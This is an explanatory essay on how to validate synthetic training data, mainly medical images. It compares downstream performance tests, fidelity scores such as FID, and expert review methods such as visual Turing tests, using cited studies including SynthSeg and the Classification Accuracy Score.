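# Validating Synthetic Training Data: Downstream Performance or Expert Judgment

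## What it means to validate synthetic training data

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a model, simulator or program generates, rather than examples recorded from the world. Developers use it when real examples are scarce, private, costly or dangerous to collect. Validating it means finding out whether it is good enough to train on. Domain experts can inspect the examples, or developers can train a model on them and measure what changes, but these two broad approaches sometimes give different answers.

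Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags a rare tumour on new scans, but it has only 40 scans of the tumour, too few to train one. A supplier offers 10,000 synthetic scans, and a radiologist opens a few dozen and finds them convincing. That is useful to know, but the synthetic tumours may still appear where such tumours never grow, and the 10,000 scans may be only slight variations on the same 40 cases. Nobody yet knows whether a classifier trained on them would miss fewer patients.

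### Generators, and two ways to use what they produce

The model or program that produces the examples is the generator. Four types matter here:

- A simulator computes examples from explicit rules. In radiology, as Sizikova, Badal and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging*, describe, it combines a digital model of a patient with a digital model of the scanner.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks in competition: one produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones.
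- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so that it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new image.
- A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, and can turn out exam questions, dialogues or clinical notes in bulk.

The type of generator affects which faults to look for. A simulator's labels are correct because the program placed the tumours, but its scans vary only in the ways its programmers thought of. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

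The hospital could add the 10,000 scans to its 40 real ones, which is augmentation, or train on the synthetic scans alone, which is replacement. Replacement requires far more of the synthetic data, which must then contain everything the model needs to learn. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tried both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the real photographs named the right class 73.1% of the time. When they replaced every training photograph with an image from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, accuracy fell to 42.7%. Augmentation had little effect. They measured it by top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's top five guesses. One synthetic set raised this accuracy by 0.2%, and all the others lowered it.

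Augmentation also makes the training set bigger, which can help by itself. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects with a model that estimates a person's age group from an ultrasound of the neck artery. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Real data alone gave 0.719. Swapping 240 real images for synthetic ones, with the total held fixed, gave 0.729, not a meaningful difference. Adding synthetic images to the full real set gave up to 0.747. That was the best result from several settings, and its confidence interval overlaps the one for real data alone, so the improvement is suggestive at most.

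### Four questions about quality

When people call synthetic data "good" they may have any of four things in mind.

One thing validation can measure is realism, meaning how hard it is to tell a synthetic example from a real one. A visual Turing test measures this directly by having readers sort a blinded mix of real and synthetic images. In the study by Peng and colleagues, a clinician sorted chest X-rays correctly 76% of the time, so the synthetic images were often recognisable.

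A synthetic example is plausible if it agrees with domain knowledge and with its own label, however lifelike it looks. A lifelike scan labelled "tumour" is a bad training example if it contains no tumour. In an example from *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a language model's summary of a patient record lists leg swelling, a symptom absent from the record. Catching such errors takes someone who knows the domain, though a program can check simple rules, such as the permitted range of a lab value. Even experts may be unable to tell whether an example matches its label. Peng and colleagues generated pairs of ultrasound images meant to show a heavier and a lighter person. An expert rated them 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, yet picked out the heavier person in only 18 of 50 pairs, chose wrongly in 16 and could not decide in the other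 16.

Validation also means checking coverage, which is how much of the variety in real cases the synthetic set contains. Coverage is a property of the whole set, so inspecting scans one at a time will not establish it. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 simulated head scans with real ones from many hospital scanners. The simulated scans all came from a single digital head with varied arteries. When plotted by simple image features, they formed a tight cluster inside the much wider spread of the real scans.

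Automatic measures of coverage need real data to compare against. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of measures, each with one for fidelity and one for diversity, on artificial data where the right answer was known. Every measure failed many of the checks and shifted with the size of the real dataset, many of them even at around 10,000 examples. The hospital has 40 examples and does not know how varied this tumour really is, so it cannot say with any confidence how much of that variety the supplier's scans contain.

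The last question is whether a model trained on the data behaves better, and only a downstream test answers it. The downstream model is trained on the synthetic data, alone or mixed with real data. A downstream test measures how that model behaves on cases not used in its training.

The answers can conflict. The clinician could often spot the synthetic X-rays as fake, but a pneumonia classifier trained on them still reached an AUROC of 0.877 on one set of real X-rays, compared with 0.908 for a classifier trained on the same number of real images. The ultrasound images failed to show body weight but still slightly improved a model that predicts it, and Peng and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned anything about weight from them. A generator that memorised the hospital's 40 scans would score very well on realism and plausibility but add nothing to the classifier.

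### The downstream gain

Call the real training data D, the synthetic set S, and the distribution of cases on which the model has to perform Q. The downstream gain is the fall in error on Q when S joins D:

gain = error_Q(model trained on D) − error_Q(model trained on D and S)

If the classifier gets 15% of cases wrong with the real scans alone and 11% wrong with the synthetic scans added, the gain is 4 percentage points. A negative gain means the synthetic data made performance worse. When synthetic data is meant to replace real data, the comparison is with a model trained on S alone.

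The result of the formula depends on Q, the model and the training recipe as well as on S. A set that helps with adults may do nothing for children. A network pretrained on millions of images may need less from S than one starting from scratch. With 10,000 synthetic scans and 40 real ones, a recipe that draws at random picks a real tumour about once in 250 draws, and a recipe that gives the real scans more weight could give a different result on the same data. Small choices of this sort matter a lot. The generator that Peng and colleagues used left watermarks on its X-rays and showed too much of the body. A classifier trained on the raw images reached an AUROC of 0.643 on one real test set, and cropping the images before training raised it to 0.792.

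The gain is also a single figure for all of S. As *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) points out, measures of task performance can score sets of synthetic images but not individual ones. If the gain is negative, the hospital learns that something in the 10,000 scans is wrong but still has to find out what it is.

### What counts as error, and on which cases

Overall error is a poor guide when a condition is rare. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that a classifier flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the classifier clears. Suppose 10 of 100 test scans show a tumour, and a classifier flags 8 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90% and its overall error is 11%. A classifier that never flags anything has a lower overall error, 10%, but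 a sensitivity of zero.

Adding the synthetic tumours to the training data could make the classifier flag more cases, so that it catches 9 of the 10 tumours but wrongly flags 18 of the 90 cases without one. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%. Overall error rises to 19%, so the formula gives a gain of minus 8 points. The hospital may well want this classifier anyway, because it finds one more tumour in exchange for nine more false alarms. That exchange is worthwhile if missing a tumour does more harm than nine false alarms. "Error" in the formula has to mean the error that the hospital cares about, and someone has to define that before running the test.

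The size of the test set matters too. If the hospital sets aside 10 of its 40 scans for testing, each patient accounts for ten percentage points of sensitivity, so the whole improvement in this example comes from one patient.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. For example, a classifier that finds every large tumour and half of the small ones would catch 9 of 10 tumours at a hospital where 8 of 10 are large, but only 6 of 10 at a screening clinic where 8 of 10 are small. Peng and colleagues saw a similar drop in a model for detecting detached retinas, trained on synthetic eye photographs. Its AUROC was 0.963 on a public dataset and 0.663 on a private one. A comparison model fine-tuned on real photographs fell about as far, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the synthetic training data probably did not cause the drop.

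### What expert review and fidelity scores measure

To reduce expert review to a number, reviewers rate each example they see, say from 1 to 5, and the set's score is the mean. Because each example is rated on its own, 10,000 copies of one excellent scan score as well as 10,000 different excellent scans. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) notes that manual inspection reveals image quality directly but is limited in assessing diversity, and that reviewers have their own biases and can review only a limited number of images.

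An average expert rating can also hide lower ratings for the images that matter most. In the study by Peng and colleagues, an expert gave 100 synthetic kidney scans a mean score of 4.16 out of 5. Scans without kidney stones averaged 4.92, but those with stones, which the classifier had to find, averaged only 3.40. However, the expert could also explain that the stones looked too round, which a gain in classifier performance would not show.

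Fidelity scores are automatic measures of similarity between synthetic and real data. The standard one for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. To compute it, one passes every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and reads off the 2,048 numbers at its last pooling layer. For each set of images one takes the mean of those numbers and their covariance, which records how they vary together. One then treats each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with that mean and covariance and calculates the distance between the clouds:

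FID = ‖mᵣ − mₛ‖² + Tr(Cᵣ + Cₛ − 2(CᵣCₛ)^(1/2))

Here mᵣ and Cᵣ are the mean and covariance of the real images, mₛ and Cₛ are those of the synthetic images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means the two sets are closer, and zero means they have the same mean and covariance.

If each image were described by a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the real and synthetic means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the real scans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A synthetic set with the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, which is far too uniform, scores 2.25. A set with the right standard deviation but a mean of 6.5 also scores 2.25. Borji considers FID a poor diagnostic tool because it can give the same score to a set with poor coverage, like the first, and one with a systematic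 distortion, like the second.

FID can also worsen when individual images seem to improve. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, study a case in which a diffusion model that took more steps produced images with better automatic ratings individually but a higher (worse) FID. Two thirds of the increase came from a drift towards simpler compositions with a single subject. A good FID also doesn't rule out absurd images. Zamzmi and colleagues show synthetic mammograms that do well on fidelity measures but have several nipple-like structures.

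A more basic problem is that an FID against the hospital's own forty scans would be close to meaningless. Heusel and colleagues computed the score from 50,000 generated images, and according to Borji, smaller samples can make the distance look larger than it is. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the size of this bias differs between generators, so comparing them at equal sample sizes does not remove it. FID also relies on a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about two million distinct entries, but forty scans can pin down variation in at most 39 directions.

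### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which of these measurements should determine whether synthetic data is valid. Those who take the downstream view judge the data by how much it improves a model's performance on real cases, whatever the examples look like. Those who take the expert view consider it fit for training only if domain experts find the examples realistic and correct, because a model can score well on a test and still have learned something false. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) defends a combined view for medical data, in which neither downstream performance nor expert judgment is enough alone, and a developer should check the dataset's measurable properties, test it on the task and have experts inspect it.

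## The case for judging synthetic data by the models it trains

People who hold the downstream view judge data by its purpose. The supplier's 10,000 scans exist to train a classifier, and the hospital cares about them only as far as that classifier finds more tumours. Ravuri and Vinyals make a similar argument, and add that it is hard to judge a generator without knowing the task. In their example, a speech model used to recognise words has to cover every way of saying them, including badly recorded ones. A model that reads text aloud only has to sound natural, even if there are many sounds it never produces. Asking a panel of listeners to rate naturalness would therefore be a suitable test only for the model that reads aloud.

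The other half of the argument is that a scan's usefulness for training depends on which other scans are in the set, while its realism does not. Many copies of one excellent scan would satisfy a panel of reviewers, but the classifier would learn almost nothing from the copies after the first.

Ravuri and Vinyals ran an experiment close to this one. BigGAN-deep generates images from random numbers, and restricting those numbers to a narrower range tends to make each image cleaner but the whole set less varied. A classifier trained on images from the narrowest range they tried correctly classified only 5.1% of real photographs. Training on the same number of images from a much wider range gave the 42.7% mentioned earlier, BigGAN-deep's best result.

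If a generator had captured the real distribution, its output could replace the real data and give the same result on any task. A worse result therefore means that the generator has missed something, however good its images look. But a generator can match the real data's score without capturing the distribution. One that memorised its training set would do so, and one that mixed perfect images with pure noise could too, because the noise need not affect how the classifier treats real photographs. These flaws matter little to someone who only wants the classifier.

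### How to run the test

The basic procedure is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. Ravuri and Vinyals count at least four independent discoveries of it. Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018), in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, set it out in steps:

1. Split the real data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Train the generator on the training set only, then generate labelled examples, with equal numbers in each class.
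3. Train a classifier on the generated examples, and use the validation set to choose which version of it to keep.
4. Measure that classifier's accuracy on the test set, and compare it with a classifier trained on the real training set.

The restriction in the second step is easy to break. If the supplier built its generator from all 40 of the hospital's scans, the 10,000 synthetic ones may include near copies of any ten the hospital sets aside for testing. The classifier would then have trained on near copies of its test scans.

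These steps measure how well synthetic data replaces real data. A hospital that plans to keep its real scans needs to measure the downstream gain defined earlier, from adding synthetic scans to the real ones. The two measures can give different results. Ravuri and Vinyals got a small gain from adding synthetic images to real photographs, but it came from some of BigGAN-deep's least varied images, which were nearly useless as a replacement. The real photographs already supplied variety, so clean synthetic images may have mattered more than varied ones.

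The two classifiers also need the same amount of training. If one trains on 40 scans and the other on 10,040, and each makes the same number of passes through its data, the second gets 251 times as many updates. Some or all of its advantage could come from the longer training. Lesort and colleagues held the total number of examples constant, so each synthetic image replaced a real one. This isolates the quality of the synthetic images, but the hospital has no reason to discard real scans. It makes more sense for the hospital to keep all the real scans in both training sets and give both classifiers the same number of updates.

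The comparison also depends on whether the real-data classifier is trained with ordinary augmentation and simple oversampling. Ordinary augmentation means flipping, rotating, cropping or brightening the real scans, and nearly every modern training recipe includes it. Simple oversampling means showing the rare class more often. Repeating each of the 40 tumours 250 times gives 10,000 tumour images without a generator. Both methods are almost free. If adding synthetic scans doesn't produce a better classifier than these methods do, the hospital has paid a supplier for a result it could have got with a few lines of code.

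Finally, developers should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, including the training of the generator, because a single run can be misleading. Lesort and colleagues used eight seeds per generator on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The original type of GAN ranked first of the six generators by its best run, at 84.4%, but last by its average, at 67.8%, because some training runs failed.

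### The Classification Accuracy Score

In 2019 Ravuri and Vinyals applied the method to ImageNet and called the result the Classification Accuracy Score. Even at BigGAN-deep's best setting, the classifier's top-one accuracy fell by a relative 41.6% and its top-five by 27.9% (the paper's abstract swaps these figures).

The standard fidelity scores did not predict this. Besides FID, researchers at the time relied on the Inception Score, which they computed by running a trained classifier on the generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many classes, but it does not measure variety within a class.

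| Training images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Top-one accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.8 | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, narrowest range | 339.1 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, range with the best FID | 214.6 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, range with the best accuracy | 109.4 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43.4 | 38.1 | 54.8% |
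| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions of real photographs | 203.9 | 8.7 | 69.9% |

VQ-VAE-2, a generator that is not a GAN, has the worst fidelity scores in the table, yet its images trained a better classifier than any setting of BigGAN-deep. The images in the last row are real photographs that VQ-VAE-2 compressed and then restored, and they look almost identical to the originals. BigGAN-deep at its best FID has better fidelity scores than these images on both measures, but the classifier trained on its output is 31 points less accurate. Across BigGAN-deep's settings, the correlation between accuracy and FID was 0.16, whereas a useful score would have a strongly negative correlation. For the Inception Score it was −0.86, so better scores went with worse classifiers.

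Ravuri and Vinyals also broke the accuracy down by class. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, failures that nobody had reported before. For six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than one trained on real photographs. These per-class results partly answer the complaint that a downstream result is a single figure for the whole set, because a developer can use them to decide which images to inspect first. The test was also cheap by then, at about ten hours and $15 of cloud computing.

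Later generators closed much of the gap. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen, a large text-to-image diffusion model, and reached 69.2% with synthetic images alone. The gap had narrowed from 30 points to 4 in four years, though this somewhat overstates the progress. Imagen had first learned from a large general collection of images and text, so its output carried knowledge from outside ImageNet. The gap was also wider, between 6.2 and 8.4 points, for the eleven other combinations of classifier and image size that the team tried.

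Their augmentation results support the downstream view more strongly. Adding 1.2 million synthetic images to the 1.2 million real ones raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.1%. The gain disappeared with 4.8 million synthetic images, and accuracy fell to 73.7% with 10.8 million. Images from the same generator helped or hurt depending on how many were added, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found the turning point by looking at them.

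The case against FID is weaker here than it was in 2019, because Azizi and colleagues found that FID and classification accuracy were highly correlated when they varied the settings of their own generator. FID can therefore be a reasonable guide for tuning some generators, but a developer can only find out whether it works for theirs by running the downstream test as well.

### Training on images that nobody would take for real

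If usefulness is separate from realism, it should be possible to train a good model on images that look fake. Domain randomisation deliberately uses such images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision model entirely in a crude simulator so that a robot could locate real objects on a table with a camera. For every training image they changed the lights, the camera position and the clutter, and covered every surface with a random colour, gradient or checked pattern. They hypothesised that, with enough variety in training, the real world would be one more variation to the model. The average error on 480 real webcam pictures was about 1.5 cm, small enough for the robot to pick objects out of clutter. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulator and reality remained.

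The best-developed case is in brain imaging. Researchers who measure the brain need software for segmentation, which means labeling each point of a scan with the structure it belongs to. This is difficult in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) because the same tissue can look bright or dark depending on the scan settings, so a network trained on one type of scan tends to fail on others. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *SynthSeg* by training a network without any real scans.

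Their starting point is a label map, a three-dimensional image in which each point holds the name of a brain structure instead of a brightness. They had 1,020 of these, most of them the output of existing software. At every training step the program picks one map and rotates, stretches and warps it to make a new anatomy. It then invents a contrast. For each structure k it draws an average brightness μₖ at random between 0 and 255 and a spread σₖ between 0 and 35, and fills in every point v that belongs to the structure from a bell curve:

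brightness(v) ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²)

The hippocampus might be nearly white and the tissue around it dark grey in one image, and the reverse in the next. The program then adds a smooth drift in brightness across the head, distorts the contrast, and blurs the image to imitate the thick slices common in hospital scans. The network is trained to recover the warped label map. The program made the image from that map, so the two match exactly, even where the original software had drawn a boundary in the wrong place. The network trained for 300,000 steps, with a new image at each.

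Billot and colleagues scored the results by Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted structure and the reference from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Conventional networks scored 0.91 on the type of scan they had trained on, and SynthSeg scored 0.88. On nine other datasets, covering different scanners, other types of MRI and computed tomography (CT), SynthSeg was the best method or tied for best. The comparison was fair because one of the conventional networks had the same architecture and ordinary augmentation as SynthSeg. On CT, SynthSeg scored 0.76 and the next best method scored 0.71, but this result comes from only six scans.

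They also tested realism directly by retraining the network with synthetic images that imitated the resolution of each target dataset, and then with images that imitated both its resolution and its contrast. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 Dice points (hundredths of the scale) in the first case and 2.6 in the second, even though each network specialised in the scans it was then tested on.

This is strong evidence against realism as a requirement, but it does not show that synthetic data can be unrealistic in every respect. SynthSeg's images have unrealistic brightness values, but their anatomy comes from real people and their labels are exact. In the previous section's terms, they fail on realism but do well on plausibility and coverage. Hoffmann (2025), in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, describes the method as putting variety ahead of authenticity and explains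 its limits. If the random ranges are too wide, the task becomes too hard, or the network uses its capacity on variation it will never encounter. The method also suits some tasks poorly. For example, nobody knows how warping a brain changes its apparent age, so a warped scan has no known correct label for a network that estimates age.

More recent work has extended the approach to other organs and ages. Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca (2025), in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, trained on a mixture of real scans and randomised synthetic ones and found that accuracy held for children up to four years older than any in the training set. They did not test how much the synthetic scans contributed to this. Yu and Zheng (2026), in *ReSeg*, trained only on varied synthetic images and segmented the liver, spleen and kidneys, which differ more between people than brain structures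 do. Their average Dice scores on two CT and two MRI datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for networks trained on real scans from the same dataset and 0.06 to 0.63 for networks trained on real scans of the other type (MRI for CT, or CT for MRI).

A model trained with SynthSeg's original recipe on the same abdominal label maps as ReSeg scored only 0.34 to 0.57. For ReSeg, Yu and Zheng changed both the network and how the images were made, including by simulating a background around the organs. Their network still averaged 0.84 without its special pretraining or extra module, so the new images probably account for much of the improvement. Both methods produce images that no radiologist would accept, and it took a downstream test to show which one worked.

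### Shortcuts and tuning on the test set

One objection is that a test score can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the data, as a well-known result in domain randomisation shows. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained car detectors on cartoonish street scenes with random textures and floating geometric shapes. They compared these with detectors trained on Virtual KITTI, a set of images designed to recreate the real test footage as closely as possible. On a 100-point precision score, two of the three detectors did better when trained on the random scenes (71.5 to 64.6 and 46.3 to 36.1), and the third did slightly worse (78.1 to 79.7).

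However, Tremblay and colleagues decided when to stop training by watching performance on the test set, and reported only the best results. They also used 100,000 random images against 2,500 realistic ones. They defend this difference because random images cost almost nothing to make, which is a fair point about value for money but leaves open whether the random images were better or just more numerous. Azizi and colleagues have a milder version of the test-set problem, because they chose their generator's settings on the same ImageNet validation images they used for the final scores.

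Repeated testing can make useless synthetic data appear to improve a model. If the hospital's classifier catches 80% of tumours and is tested on ten, it has about an 11% chance of catching all ten by luck. If the hospital tries 20 synthetic datasets that don't improve the classifier, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gives a perfect score is about 90%. The risk remains even though the results would not be fully independent in practice, since every test uses the same ten patients.

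A classifier can learn shortcuts from synthetic data. If every synthetic scan shows a tumour, for example, it can learn to recognise the generator's texture instead of the tumour. A test on real scans exposes this, because real scans lack the texture and the classifier's score doesn't improve. Developers can remove some shortcuts in advance. Hoffmann recommends giving every tissue in a synthetic image the same noise level, so that a network can't tell tissues apart by their noise. A shortcut is harder to detect when it also exists in the test data. If the hospital scanned most of its tumour patients on a newer machine, the generator may copy that machine's look into its tumours, and the test patients' scans will share it. The score then rises even though the classifier is no better at finding tumours elsewhere.

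Defenders of the downstream view reply that these are faults in particular tests, and that better tests would fix them. Developers can do all their tuning on a validation set and use the test set only once. They can report results by class and by type of patient. Most importantly, they can test on data from somewhere else, as researchers have done with skin photographs, chest X-rays and pathology slides. SynthSeg is a good example. Billot and colleagues tuned it on scans of seven people, covering three types of MRI. Its largest leads over the next best method came on CT and a fourth type of MRI, neither of which was used in the tuning, so those leads are unlikely to have come from a trick that works on only one kind of scan.

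Supporters of downstream testing can also argue that expert review would do no better with the newer machine. A synthetic tumour that reproduces the machine's look is more lifelike, so an expert might well rate it higher.

The reply is convincing where suitable test data exists. But a hospital with 40 scans of a rare tumour may be unable to get more from elsewhere, and the shortage that led it to want synthetic data also limits how well it can test that data. If all its real scans share a quirk, a downstream test on them cannot show whether a model has really improved or has only learned to rely on the quirk.

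## The case for judging synthetic data by expert review

The case for expert review is that experts know things the available data may not show. A radiologist knows where a tumour never grows and how it distorts the tissue around it, which may not be clear from a hospital's 40 scans. An expert can use this knowledge to find problems in synthetic data that a downstream test would miss. The test compares a classifier's answers with the labels of the test cases, so it cannot expose errors that those labels share or problems in situations that those cases don't include.

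Suppose 200 of the supplier's 10,000 scans show the tumour in a place where it cannot occur. If none of the ten test patients has anything unusual there, the classifier's score will not change, and the hospital may learn of the problem only when the classifier misreads a patient. A radiologist would recognise the error in any of the 200 scans, and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one by opening 150 of the 10,000 at random. The radiologist can do this before anyone trains a model on the scans.

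Real generators make mistakes like this. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates images from written radiology reports. A radiologist had already discarded the images with obvious faults, but some of the rest still showed interrupted branches of the pulmonary artery or unrealistic bones and medical devices.

### How a visual Turing test works

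Wong and colleagues asked 16 radiologists to tell 30 real chest X-rays from 30 that RoentGen had generated from the same reports, so both groups covered the same diseases. On average, the radiologists recognised 86% of the real images and 74% of the synthetic ones. Accuracy rose to 96.7% when the researchers gave each image the label that most radiologists had chosen, because different radiologists missed different images.

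A visual Turing test needs to report how often judges call synthetic images synthetic and how often they call real images synthetic, because judges may favour one answer. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN to turn a standard MRI scan of a pituitary tumour into another type of scan that takes longer to acquire. Two neuroradiologists judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images. They recognised only 19.3% of the synthetic images, but they also called 16.7% of the real ones synthetic. They therefore answered "real" more than 80% of the time for both kinds of image. This is response bias, which is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart.

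A standard measure of discrimination is d′ (d-prime). Let H be the share of synthetic images that readers call synthetic, and F the share of real images that they call synthetic. The function z converts each share to its position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A reader who cannot tell the images apart has a d′ of zero, however often that reader answers "real".

The measure distinguishes between two studies in which readers took most of the synthetic images for real. One is the pituitary study. In the other, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists viewed 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. But Wang's radiologists rarely called a real image synthetic, so their "synthetic" verdicts were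 informative. The d′ values below are calculated from each study's pooled percentages.

| Study | Synthetic images called synthetic | Real images called synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, pituitary MRI | 19.3% | 16.7% | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, chest X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| Wong and colleagues, chest X-rays | 74% | 14% | 1.7 |

Another way to deal with response bias is a forced choice, in which the reader sees a real and a synthetic image side by side and has to say which is which. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the synthetic X-rays that he or she had earlier mistaken for real, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the synthetic image 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images contained visible clues that the readers had not acted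 on without a real image for comparison.

The result also depended heavily on the reader. On the gpt-image-2 pairs, the radiologist with 20 years of experience was right 98% of the time, and the one with four years was right 61% of the time.

### What a score of 50% can show

In a forced-choice test, readers try to tell synthetic images from real ones. In *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images*, Liu, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) worked out when an accuracy of 50% shows that the synthetic images match the real ones.

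A reader's accuracy in a forced choice equals that reader's AUROC for telling real images from synthetic ones. Liu and colleagues considered an ideal observer, a hypothetical reader who uses all the statistical information in an image. This observer knows how probable any image x is among real images, q_real(x), and among synthetic ones, q_syn(x). It divides the first by the second and picks the image with the higher ratio as the real one. Its score is then, to a close approximation,

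AUROC ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(2D)), where D = −ln ∫ √(q_real(x) · q_syn(x)) dx

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and D is the Bhattacharyya distance between the distributions of real and synthetic images. D is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so an ideal observer scores 0.5 only in that case.

A human reader's score of 50% shows much less. If synthetic scans matched real ones except that their brightness, which follows a bell curve, was one standard deviation higher on average, D would be 1/8 and the ideal observer would score 0.76. A radiologist who ignored overall brightness, or adjusted it on the screen, would score 0.5. A classifier trained on a mix of the two could still learn to use the difference. In Liu's terms, the human reader reduces each image to a single impression of how real it looks, and a score of 50% shows only that this impression is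 the same for both groups. Nobody can compute the ideal observer's score exactly for real scans, because their distribution is unknown.

Small samples weaken the conclusion further. Liu and colleagues had six experts judge 50 pairs of positron emission tomography (PET) images, and the experts' scores ranged from 44% to 58%. But someone guessing on 50 pairs will usually score between 36% and 64%. A study needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reader whose true accuracy is 60% from one who is guessing.

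Liu and colleagues concluded that the experts had limited ability to spot the synthetic images, but the confidence ratings suggest that some images were recognizably synthetic. The experts were highly confident in 105 of their 300 choices and got 71 of those (68%) right. They got 48% of the other 195 right.

### From realism to plausibility

Realism tests become less useful to developers as generators improve. If readers score near 50% on each of three generators, the test cannot rank them, and readers cannot see any differences that remain.

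A synthetic X-ray can also look realistic for reasons unrelated to how well the generator depicts disease. Wang and colleagues made half of their synthetic X-rays from text alone and the other half by using the generator to add disease to a real, normal X-ray. Readers identified 56.1% of the text-only images as synthetic, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, probably because the ribs, noise and grey levels came from a real patient. A generator that returned the normal X-ray unchanged would produce a realistic image without the disease. Wang and colleagues did not check whether their images showed the right disease, and they warn against interpreting their results as evidence that they did.

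The case for expert review is strongest when experts judge whether the data is plausible. A reviewer could then approve SynthSeg's images for their anatomy and labels, but would have to know in advance that the strange brightness values are harmless for segmentation.

Blind diagnosis is one way to test plausibility. Before their visual Turing test, Wong and colleagues had the same radiologists describe what was wrong in each of the 60 X-rays, without telling them that any were synthetic. Their descriptions agreed with the original report for 55% of the real images and 59% of the synthetic ones, a difference that chance could explain. So images that the panel could nearly always recognise as synthetic still showed disease about as clearly as real ones. The standard was lenient, though, since a description counted as agreeing if it contained at least one finding from the report.

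Eye tracking might give a hidden measure of realism during such a task. *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), which released its eye-tracking recordings, found that radiologists' pupils were larger on average for real images than for synthetic ones, even when the radiologists did not know that synthetic images were present. But pupils also shrink when an image is brighter, so the difference may reflect brightness rather than suspicion.

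Quality ratings are quicker to collect but harder to interpret. Wu's two neuroradiologists gave the synthetic MRI scans an average of 2.96 out of 4 for image quality and the real ones 3.12. The p-value was 0.051, and Wu and colleagues call the synthetic scans noninferior. Narrowly failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, and readers can't tell from a single score what is wrong with the images.

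Checklists are more informative because they break the judgment into parts. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a blinded review of 140 synthetic patient records for a language model that advises on liver cancer. Raters scored the records on six criteria, including whether the statement about the cancer's spread matched the imaging report and whether the laboratory results fit together. They had to explain in writing any score of 3 or below, which gives developers something specific to fix.

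### Training a generator on a pathologist's verdicts

Expert review can also improve a generator. Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with images of bone marrow cells in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*. Pathologists classify and count these cells to diagnose blood cancers. Sun and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 2,048 small images, 128 for each of 16 cell types, and held back another 32 of each type for testing.

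A pathologist then inspected 3,936 synthetic images against seven criteria:

- the size of the cell
- the shape and size of its nucleus
- the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus
- the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm
- the pattern of the chromatin, the DNA-bearing material in the nucleus
- inclusions (foreign or abnormal bodies in the cell)
- granules

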